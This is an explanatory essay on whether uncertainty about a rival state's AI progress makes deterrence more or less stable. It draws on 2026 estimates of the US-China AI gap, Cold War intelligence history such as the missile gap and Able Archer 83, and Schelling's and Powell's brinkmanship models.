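# Whether uncertainty about a rival's AI progress makes deterrence more or less stable

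## The question, and four kinds of uncertainty

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the act would fail or do it more harm than good. The modern theory developed around nuclear weapons. For example, a country practises deterrence when it keeps missiles on submarines and lets everyone know it would fire them at an attacker. Strategists now ask how well the theory holds for rivals that are also competing in artificial intelligence. They have in mind two states that can each do the other great harm. Each is developing AI that could shift the balance of power between them, and neither can see clearly how far the other has come.

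In most of the current debate, the two states are the United States and China. The capability they fear is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly all of them. Some argue that conflict is more likely when a state doesn't know how close its rival is to building such AI. Others argue that uncertainty about the consequences of a bold move is a large part of what keeps the peace.

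### Two claims about not knowing

Pessimists start with a government that cannot tell whether its rival is three years or three months from a decisive AI system. Preparing for three months when the truth is three years wastes money and alarms the rival, but preparing for three years when the truth is three months may leave the government permanently subordinate. A careful government therefore plans for the shorter date, speeds up its own programme and hides its work. The rival notices the acceleration, cannot see the motive, and reasons the same way. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make others feel less safe. Eventually one of the two may decide that it is losing, and that attacking the other's data centres now, despite the terrible consequences, is better than living under its power later. This argument is hard to dismiss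 because it doesn't require either government to be aggressive or irrational.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, argues that a state is less likely to escalate if it believes it has time to respond to an AI-based disruption, but finds preventive war attractive if it fears its opponent is about to gain an advantage.

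The optimists argue that uncertainty about a rival's response discourages bold moves. A government considering bombing a data centre, or racing openly for dominance, does not know whether the other side will respond with a diplomatic protest, an attack on its power grid, or missiles. Nor can it be sure that either government will stay in control once a crisis begins. When both sides have nuclear weapons, even a small chance of the worst response outweighs large possible gains, so each avoids steps whose consequences it cannot contain. A state that knew exactly what its rival would tolerate would be less restrained, because it could go right up to that limit every time. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea into a theory of threats that leave something to chance. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, applies deterrence to AI by having rivals threaten to sabotage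 a bid for AI dominance.

Pruet and colleagues write that poor awareness of a rival can raise fears that invite an early attack, but that better understanding can also encourage adventurism by making a state confident that it would win.

### Striking first and striking early

Three more terms are needed, and writers on AI often blur them.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war is near. Bombers parked in the open on a few airfields undermine it because a first strike destroys them on the ground. Submarines hidden at sea survive such a strike and can shoot back, so they support it.

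Preemption is striking because an attack by the other side seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on 5 June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in the Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. Prevention is striking a rival now because the attacker expects it to be stronger and more dangerous later. When Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no attack under way, but Israel's government feared what Iraq would be able to do some years later.

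A preemptive attack is based on signs that a government can observe over hours or days, such as troop movements and fuelled missiles, while a preventive attack is based on a forecast and is therefore far more vulnerable to mistakes about a rival's technological progress. Two states can also have good crisis stability and still be tempted to attack preventively, because secure submarines remove the advantage of shooting first this week but not the fear of the balance of power five years from now.

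Most of the worry about AI concerns preventive strikes. Pruet and colleagues describe a lagging state that might "preemptively hobble" the leader's AI capability, but by the ordinary distinction that strike would be preventive, because in their scenario the leader is not about to attack.

### Four things a state may not know

The word "uncertainty" covers several different gaps in knowledge here, and the two schools mostly have different ones in mind.

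*Progress uncertainty* is not knowing how far a rival has come towards a new capability. AI progress is hard to observe because much of the work leaves little visible evidence. Pruet and colleagues point out that advances made in a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside.

*Threshold uncertainty* is not knowing which acts would make a rival respond with force, or how resolved the rival is. A government that cuts the power to a foreign AI laboratory cannot be sure whether the other side will treat this as a nuisance or an act of war. States sometimes try to reduce this uncertainty by announcing a red line, a limit whose crossing is meant to trigger a response, but others may still doubt that the response will come.

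*Escalation risk* is the chance that a crisis leads to war without either side choosing it, which distinguishes it from threshold uncertainty. For example, on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the pilot of an American spy plane lost his way and strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet commanders sent up fighters.

*Payoff uncertainty* is not knowing how much power the new technology would give the first state to have it. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with a two-nation example. One nation leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's programme or wait. If capabilities improve gently as resources grow, the laggard loses more by attacking than by waiting. If capabilities jump abruptly to a decisive level, it has a much stronger reason to attack, because the damage it expects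 from waiting may exceed the damage from a war. Pruet and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields such as cyber security.

Nobody knows which case is the real one. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and still concludes that it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would need to turn it into wealth, military capability and influence, and it could fail to do so. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, went further in April 2026, arguing that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage. But a tenfold speed-up in research could matter a great deal even without AGI. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI accelerating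 undersea sensing by that factor from 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century's worth of work, well within the service life of missile submarines whose value depends on being hard to find.

### Why both schools can be right

A rough inequality puts the four uncertainties in one place. For a government weighing an attack on a rival's AI programme, attacking looks better than waiting when

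p × L > C + q × R + e × W

Here p is the chance that the rival, left alone, will reach the capability first, L is the loss that would follow, and C is the direct cost of the attack. The chance that the rival deliberately retaliates is q, and R is the harm that retaliation would do. The chance that the crisis leads to an unintended war is e, and W is the harm from that war. Progress uncertainty is doubt about p and payoff uncertainty is doubt about L, both of which are on the side of the inequality that counts in favour of attacking. Threshold uncertainty and escalation risk concern q and e, which are on the side that counts against it.

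Some invented numbers show how much the decision depends on the right-hand side. If the loss L is 100, the cost C is 5, and the attacker expects no retaliation or accident, attacking is worthwhile once p exceeds 5 percent. That is a low threshold for a government that cannot see into its rival's laboratories. If there is also a 20 percent chance of retaliation with damage of 100, and a 10 percent chance of an unintended war with damage of 300, the right-hand side rises from 5 to 55. The government must then be more than 55 percent sure that its rival is about to win. Uncertainty can therefore make the same government more afraid of both waiting and attacking than it would be with full information.

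The inequality overstates the case for attack in one respect, by assuming that the attack works. If sabotage delays a programme by only a few months, the left-hand side shrinks and the case weakens.

It also exposes a premise that each school tends to leave unstated. Not knowing p does not by itself make p larger. A government becomes more worried if it loses confidence that its rival is ten years behind, but less worried if it begins to doubt that its rival is about to finish. The argument for instability therefore requires either that leaders act on the worst plausible value of p, or that the loss be so large that even a small chance of it is intolerable. The argument for stability has a similar weakness. Doubt about a rival's response restrains a state that would otherwise expect to go unpunished, but it may embolden one that would otherwise have been certain of punishment.

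Payoff uncertainty is the hardest of the four to pin down. If the government in the example thinks a loss of 100 and a loss of only 20 are equally likely, the average is 60, and attacking now makes sense only if it is about 92 percent sure of its rival's progress. This uncertainty makes a leader who goes by the average less inclined to attack, but it doesn't restrain one who plans for the worst. Pruet and colleagues suspect that uncertainty already has a similar calming effect, because governments unsure whether AI will undermine their defences put off costly measures to adapt. The result may be what the researchers call "false stability", which would last only as long as the uncertainty.

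### How far apart the rivals looked in 2026

Progress uncertainty exists in practice. During 2026, several competent organisations published estimates of how far one rival was behind another, and these ranged from about two months to about eight.

Part of the spread comes from comparing different things. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on average on its combined index of many benchmarks. The lag was six months under a stricter rule for counting a model as caught up. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills. It found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months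 through most of 2025. AISI warned against drawing inferences about other capabilities. The lag on the cyber index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven months by October. None of these figures is a comparison between countries. People often treat them as one because the leading open models come from Chinese companies, but Chinese companies can keep models closed too.

Estimates that do compare the two countries, or their companies, vary just as widely. The Cipher Brief opinion piece put the American lead at two to three months without naming a source. The clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in the spring. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed it about eight months behind the frontier on its own tests, some of them non-public, but found that it looked only about two months behind on DeepSeek's self-reported results.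 DeepSeek's technical paper conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Opinion also swung quickly. After the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the six-to-twelve-month lead American policymakers had relied on may have collapsed. CAISI's preliminary estimate of the model's cyber ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wide margin of error. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, a figure that does not translate into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months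 behind.

None of these comparisons adequately covers unreleased models. CAISI compares publicly released models, and Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable ones, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI's own table lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and gives no score for it. Unreleased models matter most to an intelligence service that wants to know how close a rival is to a decisive system.

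Even an exact measure of today's gap between American and Chinese AI would not show how long the gap will last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow closely on American work. The size of the gap also may not be what worries people. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. No one had a clear answer, and she attributes part of the unease to a suspicion that China has some secret advantage that the benchmarks miss.

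## Worst-case planning in the Cold War, 1945 to 1983

For four years after 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its intelligence agencies expected the monopoly to last several more years. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953. Soviet scientists exploded one the next month. After that, American forecasters had reason to err on the high side, and for much of the 1950s their estimates of Soviet bombers and long-range missiles were far too high. A few officials and generals wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations considered preventive war but rejected it and built more weapons instead.

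### Bombers that might not survive

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that a country deters attack only with the weapons it could still deliver after a surprise attack. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. His view differed from that of most commentators, who by the late 1950s believed that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made a general war close to impossible.

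One journalist wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs, an attack would appeal only to a madman. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. Any survivors would then need orders to retaliate, enough fuel to reach Soviet territory, a way through the air defences, and targets that civil defence had not already protected. Wohlstetter worked out from congressional hearings that about 4 percent of the bomber force was in the air at any time, not the third that many Americans assumed. The rest sat on the ground, where a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy a squadron worth half a billion.

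Thomas Schelling compared the danger of surprise attack to a gun duel in a Western. If whoever shoots first survives and whoever waits dies, even a man who wants no fight has reason to draw. If both are sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither gains by shooting first. Protecting nuclear forces against a first strike also makes accidental war less likely, because a government sure it can retaliate can wait to see whether an alarm is false.

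Wohlstetter also disputed the claim that uncertainty itself deters. He argued that an attacker picks the day, knows its own forces and can study the defender's weak points for years, so the defender's ignorance of the number or accuracy of the attacker's missiles will not deter it. He recalled the British commander in the Far East who found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan" on 3 December 1941, days before Japan attacked. This is a good reply to the view that uncertainty in general is a safeguard, but a weaker one to the view that an attacker fears the aftermath, which it cannot study in advance in the same way.

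Wohlstetter mocked plans that relied on a cooperative enemy, and he wanted planners to assume the most damaging attack a sensible enemy could mount. That rule is sound for designing a force that has to survive, but planners can't use it to estimate how many missiles the enemy actually has. Washington soon got that number badly wrong.

### When suspicion compounds

Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two calm and rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued in 1980. Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs with a gun at night and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, and each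 further guess seems to add a reason to fire.

Some invented numbers show when this reasoning leads to shooting. If both sides wait, each gets 0. A side that strikes first and alone gets -20, because even a successful attack is costly. A side that waits and is struck gets -100. If both strike, each gets -60. Let q be the chance that the other side will strike. Then

waiting is worth -100q

striking is worth -20(1 - q) - 60q, which is -20 - 40q

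Striking is better when 60q is greater than 20, so a state strikes if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to strike. More generally, this threshold depends on how much the state loses from each possible mistake. It loses 20 by attacking a rival that would have waited, and an extra 40 by waiting for a rival that attacks. A protected force reduces the second loss, so a government can tolerate more suspicion before it strikes. If the payoff from being struck while waiting were -70 instead of -100, the threshold would rise from one third to two thirds.

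Schelling then gave each side some basic chance of attacking through madness, accident or a hidden taste for war, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. He expected their fears to build on one another, but they didn't. With the payoffs above, suppose that each government has a 20 percent chance of such an attack. Each sees that 20 is below the limit, knows that the other sees this too, and waits, so each one's chance of attacking stays at 20 percent. If one government's figure is 40 percent, the other is certain to strike, and the first, knowing this, strikes as well. Each side's guesses about what the other is thinking therefore add nothing to the danger unless the basic risks are already enough to start a war.

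Fear compounds when people respond to it by becoming more likely to shoot instead of choosing the better option. A householder's nervousness makes a burglar nervous, which frightens the householder further. A committee can behave like this even if each member is rational, because more members vote for war as the threat rises. So can a government that depends on an imperfect warning system. The system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and reducing one error increases the other. As the chance of attack rises, it makes sense for the government to launch on less evidence. That makes a mistaken launch more likely, and the other side has to adjust in turn.

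Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 5 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances would settle at 10 percent. If each side reacts more strongly and adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both would settle at 50 percent, well above the level at which even a calm government would strike.

Schelling's reassuring result therefore depends on an assumption that governments rarely meet, which is that both players can see the basic risks. He assumed this deliberately, because otherwise each player would have to guess at the other's guesses without end. Two rivals can live with a danger they both see clearly, provided it is below the limit. He concluded that some secrets are not worth keeping, above all the fact that one is not planning an attack, and that a rich state might even gain by paying for its rival's alarm system. But he admitted that nobody can easily inspect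 how much evidence a rival will require before launching in a crisis. Wohlstetter was more doubtful still. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Wohlstetter objected that a camera at 40,000 feet cannot show intentions.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers, a new type that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice that many and that the factory would build them faster with practice. The National Intelligence Estimate of 1956, the intelligence agencies' joint forecast, predicted a Soviet force of up to 500 bombers within four or five years.

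*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of declassified papers, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how CIA economists corrected the Air Force's estimate of Soviet Bison bomber production. In photographs of the planes' tail numbers, the economists found numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9, which suggested that the factory built the planes in batches of five, not ten. Output was about half what the Air Force believed. Some analysts later speculated that the Bisons at a Soviet air show had flown past twice, making the fleet look larger, but this has not been confirmed.

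The agencies dropped the bomber forecast after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket it had also tested as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). By Kaplan's account, Air Force Intelligence kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The forecasters had assumed from the start that the Soviet Union wanted a force big enough to destroy America's, and with the new rocket they could keep that assumption. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting of missiles in mass production.

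Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared the February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. Bird and Bird include the analysts' figures.

| Middle of | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
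| 1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The joint forecast for 1961 was at least 35 times too high, even though the agencies meant it as an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably build, not as a worst case. The doubters' estimates were also far too high. In the State Department's text of the *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200.

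Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who had worked on the estimates, explained the failure in a 1968 review that forms the core of the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The analysts knew much about the Soviet missile from its test flights but almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union was making. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but American planners needed some, and the threat seemed too serious for them to say nothing. They decided not to treat the lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles as evidence that there were none.

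By early 1960 the forecast of a large Soviet missile force had become harder to defend, because nobody had found a single launch site outside the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that building a large force would have taken up to 500,000 construction workers, and that someone should have seen traces of them. But spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when Soviet forces shot down a plane on 1 May 1960.

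Self-interest as well as caution shaped the forecasts. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would run, and the Air Force's forecasts were the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. When CIA scientists noticed that the Soviet Union had almost stopped testing ICBMs in 1958, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile told Senator Stuart Symington that the agency was undercounting Soviet missiles. Symington, who wanted to be president, took up the cause.

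Satellite photographs and a spy helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than American intelligence agencies had estimated. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about Soviet missile strength. The June 1961 estimate still gave 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. By September, with much more of the country photographed, the agencies had cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The first Soviet ICBM was clumsy and could not be kept fueled for long, so Moscow had chosen to build only a few while it worked on better ones.

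The United States had meanwhile started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Bird and Bird judge that it was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. It kept building missiles after the gap had disappeared, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. The Soviet Union, whose missile buildup in 1960 was mostly on paper, had about 1,500 by the early 1970s.

This history is the best evidence for the pessimists, though it supports only part of their case. Uncertainty about the size of a rival's programme led to a vast and partly needless build-up but no attack, even though, according to CIA records, analysts regarded mid-1961 as the time of greatest Soviet opportunity. Some of the build-up made war less likely because, as Wohlstetter had wanted, missiles on submarines and in hardened silos were much harder to destroy than bombers on a runway.

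### What happened when the truth came out

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, publicly exposed the Soviet bluff about its nuclear strength in a speech to businessmen in Virginia. He listed 600 heavy bombers, six Polaris submarines with 96 missiles and dozens of ICBMs. He said the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The speech was meant for Khrushchev, who was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, and for allies who had believed his boasts.

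The next year was not quieter, despite the clarity Gilpatric's speech provided. Khrushchev had dropped his latest Berlin deadline, but he did so a few days before the speech, so the speech was not the cause. Six days after it, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly. The plan called for 40 launchers within reach of the United States, which would quickly have roughly doubled the Soviet total, since the Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers at home by the middle of that year. The crisis that followed in October is the standard example of a contest in taking risks, which Schelling's later work explains.

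Roger Hilsman, who ran intelligence at the State Department, wrote in his memoir that Khrushchev already knew he was behind in missiles, but was frightened to learn that the Americans knew it too. Their ignorance had been protecting the Soviet Union, because a few launchers and loud boasts had provided some of the deterrence of 200 missiles.

Historians accept part of this. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in their study of the crisis, think that the missile imbalance and Berlin explain the decision better than concern for Cuba does. Khrushchev's memoirs put the defence of Cuba first and the balance of power second, and he had good reason to expect an invasion, since the CIA had landed a force of exiles there in April 1961. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked with Soviet records, give weight to both motives. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey. Few historians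 doubt that Soviet weakness mattered, but the argument that the speech itself caused the decision rests mostly on timing and plausibility, and Khrushchev would have had the same shortage of missiles if Gilpatric had not spoken.

Even so, the episode suggests that transparency does not always make deterrence more stable. The satellites removed an American fear that the Soviet Union was about to pull ahead, but they also deprived Khrushchev of an easy bluff, and he looked for a substitute.

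### The security dilemma

The missile gap might look like a case of two frightened states misreading each other. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. If a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, or if the side that moves first wins quickly, each state has to fear even a small lead. If states can tell the weapons apart, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming others, and a state that chooses offensive arms reveals its aggressive intent.

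The worst case is when attackers have the advantage and the same weapons serve for attack and defence, because two states that both want only safety may still race or fight. If defenders have the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike, the security dilemma remains, though both states can usually find enough security. If attackers have the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, suspicion is less of a problem, though an aggressor may still strike. If defenders have the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, peaceful states have little to fear from each other.

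Nuclear forces fitted more than one of these cases. Submarine missiles of the 1960s and 1970s could hit cities but were not accurate enough to destroy missiles in silos, so they left the other side's ability to retaliate intact. By contrast, the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey stood in the open close to the Soviet Union and were unlikely to survive an attack, so they were useful mainly for striking first. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that missiles based this way might look like preparation for a first strike even if nobody in Washington intended one.

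Jervis's argument assumes that both states would be content if they felt safe. Randall Schweller and other critics have objected that if one of them is bent on expansion, the other's suspicion is justified. American analysts had disagreed about Soviet aims in 1960. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while most of the agencies thought it wanted a strong deterrent and the means to apply pressure. Counting launchers did not settle the question. The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 because its first model was poor, so the low count was weak evidence of what it would do with a good one.

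### Able Archer 83

By 1983 each side had thousands of warheads that could survive an attack, but some American officials later concluded that Moscow had come close to expecting a Western attack. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been watching for signs that the West was preparing to strike, in an operation called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for a nuclear missile attack. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed they could reach Soviet command centres within minutes. In September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a malfunction.

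In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons with new message formats and procedures. Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American analysts who reviewed the evidence in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not feared an imminent attack and that the talk of war was largely propaganda.

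The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, rejected that judgement in a secret report of February 1990, released in 2015. It concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The board cited the unusual alerts, RYaN, and a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power relative to American power and showed the score falling towards a level that Moscow considered dangerous. According to papers released in 2021, some Soviet air units had also received orders to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

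The historian Vojtech Mastny doubted that the Able Archer exercise brought the two sides near to war, and Mark Kramer has pointed out that Politburo records show no alarm over it. Simon Miles, drawing on Soviet-bloc archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argued that Eastern intelligence services understood Able Archer to be an exercise and that RYaN was still far from a working warning system. RYaN's reports also did not reliably reflect what officers in the field believed. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that his colleagues passed on alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, not because they expected a war.

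The Soviet military could have gone on alert without the Politburo panicking. A military that readies some aircraft during a rival's nuclear exercise lowers the amount of evidence it needs before acting, as Schelling described. That raises the danger of a mistake even if nobody has decided to strike, and nothing in the Soviet records so far shows leaders close to such a decision. The evidence better supports the sceptics' view of the Politburo and the board's view of the risk of an accident.

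Incomplete information also helped at one point. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against raising the American alert. The board called his decision fortunate but ill-informed, since he did not know how worried Moscow might be. An officer who knew more about the Soviet preparations might have matched them, which would have given Soviet officers one of the signs of attack they were watching for.

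## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, and brinkmanship models

The American board that reviewed Able Archer feared a war that neither government would have chosen. More than twenty years earlier, Schelling had argued that a government can use the danger of such a war to pressure a rival.

### Why the plain threat fails

Suppose each superpower can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union seizes West Berlin although the United States has threatened nuclear war if it does. The American president must choose between losing West Berlin and losing most American cities. He will give up Berlin, and Soviet leaders know this before they move, so the threat does not deter them. Soviet nuclear threats fail for the same reason. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asks why two such arsenals do not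 cancel each other out.

Making the threat vaguer does not help. A government that says it *may* retaliate admits that it may not, and Schelling points out that the rival will then ask which the government would prefer when the time comes. If the rival goes ahead and the government does nothing, the rival learns that the government holds back when it is free to choose.

Schelling proposed a threat whose final outcome the threatener does not fully control. He imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but the hitchhiker doesn't believe him. So the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. Every second at that speed risks a crash that neither man wants, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by throwing out the gun. The tactic would fail if the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an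 hour and certain to crash at sixty, because the driver would never reach sixty and the hitchhiker would know it.

The danger of unintended war between states comes from false alarms, panic, officers who exceed their orders, and governments that misread each other. If Soviet leaders noticed that American forces went on alert whenever the Soviet Union acted aggressively, and that accidents were more likely during alerts, they would have a reason for restraint even if they were sure that no president would choose war.

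The method also depends on the threatener's aim. Standing in the way may be enough to stop a rival from starting something, but to make a rival stop or undo something, the threatener usually has to start the danger first and keep it going until the rival complies. Schelling's ideal device for this is a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a small, known chance of setting off total war. Nobody can switch it off until the rival gives way. The daily chance has to be small, or war might start before the rival has time to comply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne treats an autonomous weapon that its owner cannot call back as a threat that leaves something to chance, and notes that the fear it inspires is useful only if the enemy has not switched on one of its own.

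A limited war can serve as a threat that leaves something to chance. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) treats raising the risk of a larger war as a main consequence of fighting a small one, and potentially a main purpose. A Western force in Europe too weak to stop a Soviet invasion could therefore still deter one, because each day of fighting would add to the chance of a general war. If the Soviet Union invaded anyway and that chance was one in twenty, the West would have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding general war. It would not have to choose between starting a suicidal war and being exposed as bluffing.

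Schelling called this brinkmanship. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, where neither the people roped together on it nor anyone watching can tell exactly how likely they are to slip. He objected to the usual picture of two people at the edge of a cliff, each able to decide whether to jump.

### How much risk is too much

Suppose a state gains 10 if its rival backs down, gets 0 if it backs down itself, and loses 100 if the crisis ends in nuclear war. If r is the chance of war, pressing on is worth

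10 × (1 - r) - 100 × r

This is above zero as long as r is below 10/110, or 1 in 11. Once the risk passes about 9 percent, the state does better to stop. Powell calls the largest risk a state would run in order to prevail its *resolve*, and gives the general formula

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

where w is the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, had earlier given this idea of a critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction.)

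Under this formula, two states with equal arsenals can differ in resolve. If the other state would lose 10 by submitting, perhaps because the dispute is over its own territory, its resolve is 20/110, or about 18 percent. It will therefore accept twice as much risk of war as its rival, even though war would be equally bad for both.

The limit of 1 in 11 assumes that a state is sure to win if it runs the risk, but in a real crisis it can't be sure. In Schelling's example, each week that a dispute goes on carries a 1 percent risk of disaster. With the payoffs above, that risk lowers the state's expected payoff by about 1 for each week it stays, and it wins 10 only if the rival gives up during that week. Staying is therefore worthwhile only while the rival's chance of giving up that week is above about one in ten. Because the risk run in earlier weeks doesn't affect this calculation, a government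 can make a reasonable-looking decision to stay each week and still end up running a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bidders offer risk instead of money. The state willing to bear more risk wins, but both states run the risk until the loser drops out. People can bid in an ordinary auction without much hope of winning because losers pay nothing, but a losing bid in brinkmanship may end in nuclear war.

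### What each side knows about the other's resolve

If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute state knows its rival will outlast it however hard it pushes, so it backs down immediately rather than risk nuclear war for nothing. This holds even if neither side knows exactly how much risk the other would take, as long as they agree on who would take more.

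The danger arises when each state can believe that it is the tougher one. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival will back down at once. If the rival doesn't, the state expects to hold on until the risk of war reaches 3 percent and then give up. The expected value of standing firm is 10 × 0.3 - 3 × 0.7, or 0.9, so the state stands firm. If the rival has made the same calculation and neither backs down, they run a 3 percent chance of nuclear war over a dispute that one of them might have conceded at the start. With these numbers, neither would begin a crisis if it thought the chance of the other backing down at once was below about 23 percent.

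Powell's 2003 model is more general, since resolve can take any value and each state has a range of beliefs about the other. In his main illustration, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer would raise its chance of winning by too little. As one state becomes more convinced that the other is tough, the risk of disaster rises and then falls, peaking where the balance of resolve is hardest to judge. Powell says his figures are only meant to be suggestive.

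The possibility of accident makes the threat believable, since war can happen without anyone choosing it. Doubt about resolve gives a government a reason to use the threat, because holding on in a dangerous crisis can impress only a rival who was unsure how determined that government was. In these models, the same doubt causes the crisis, and two states that were certain of each other's resolve would not have had the confrontation. Optimists are right, though, that not knowing how a rival will respond makes leaders careful once they are in one.

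However, Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable, and that the more resolute state may not prevail. The numbers above illustrate one way the first result could arise. A state that wrongly gives its rival only a 10 percent chance of folding is deterred from issuing a challenge. If its spies then report that the true figure is 40 percent, it issues one, and the rival may still not fold.

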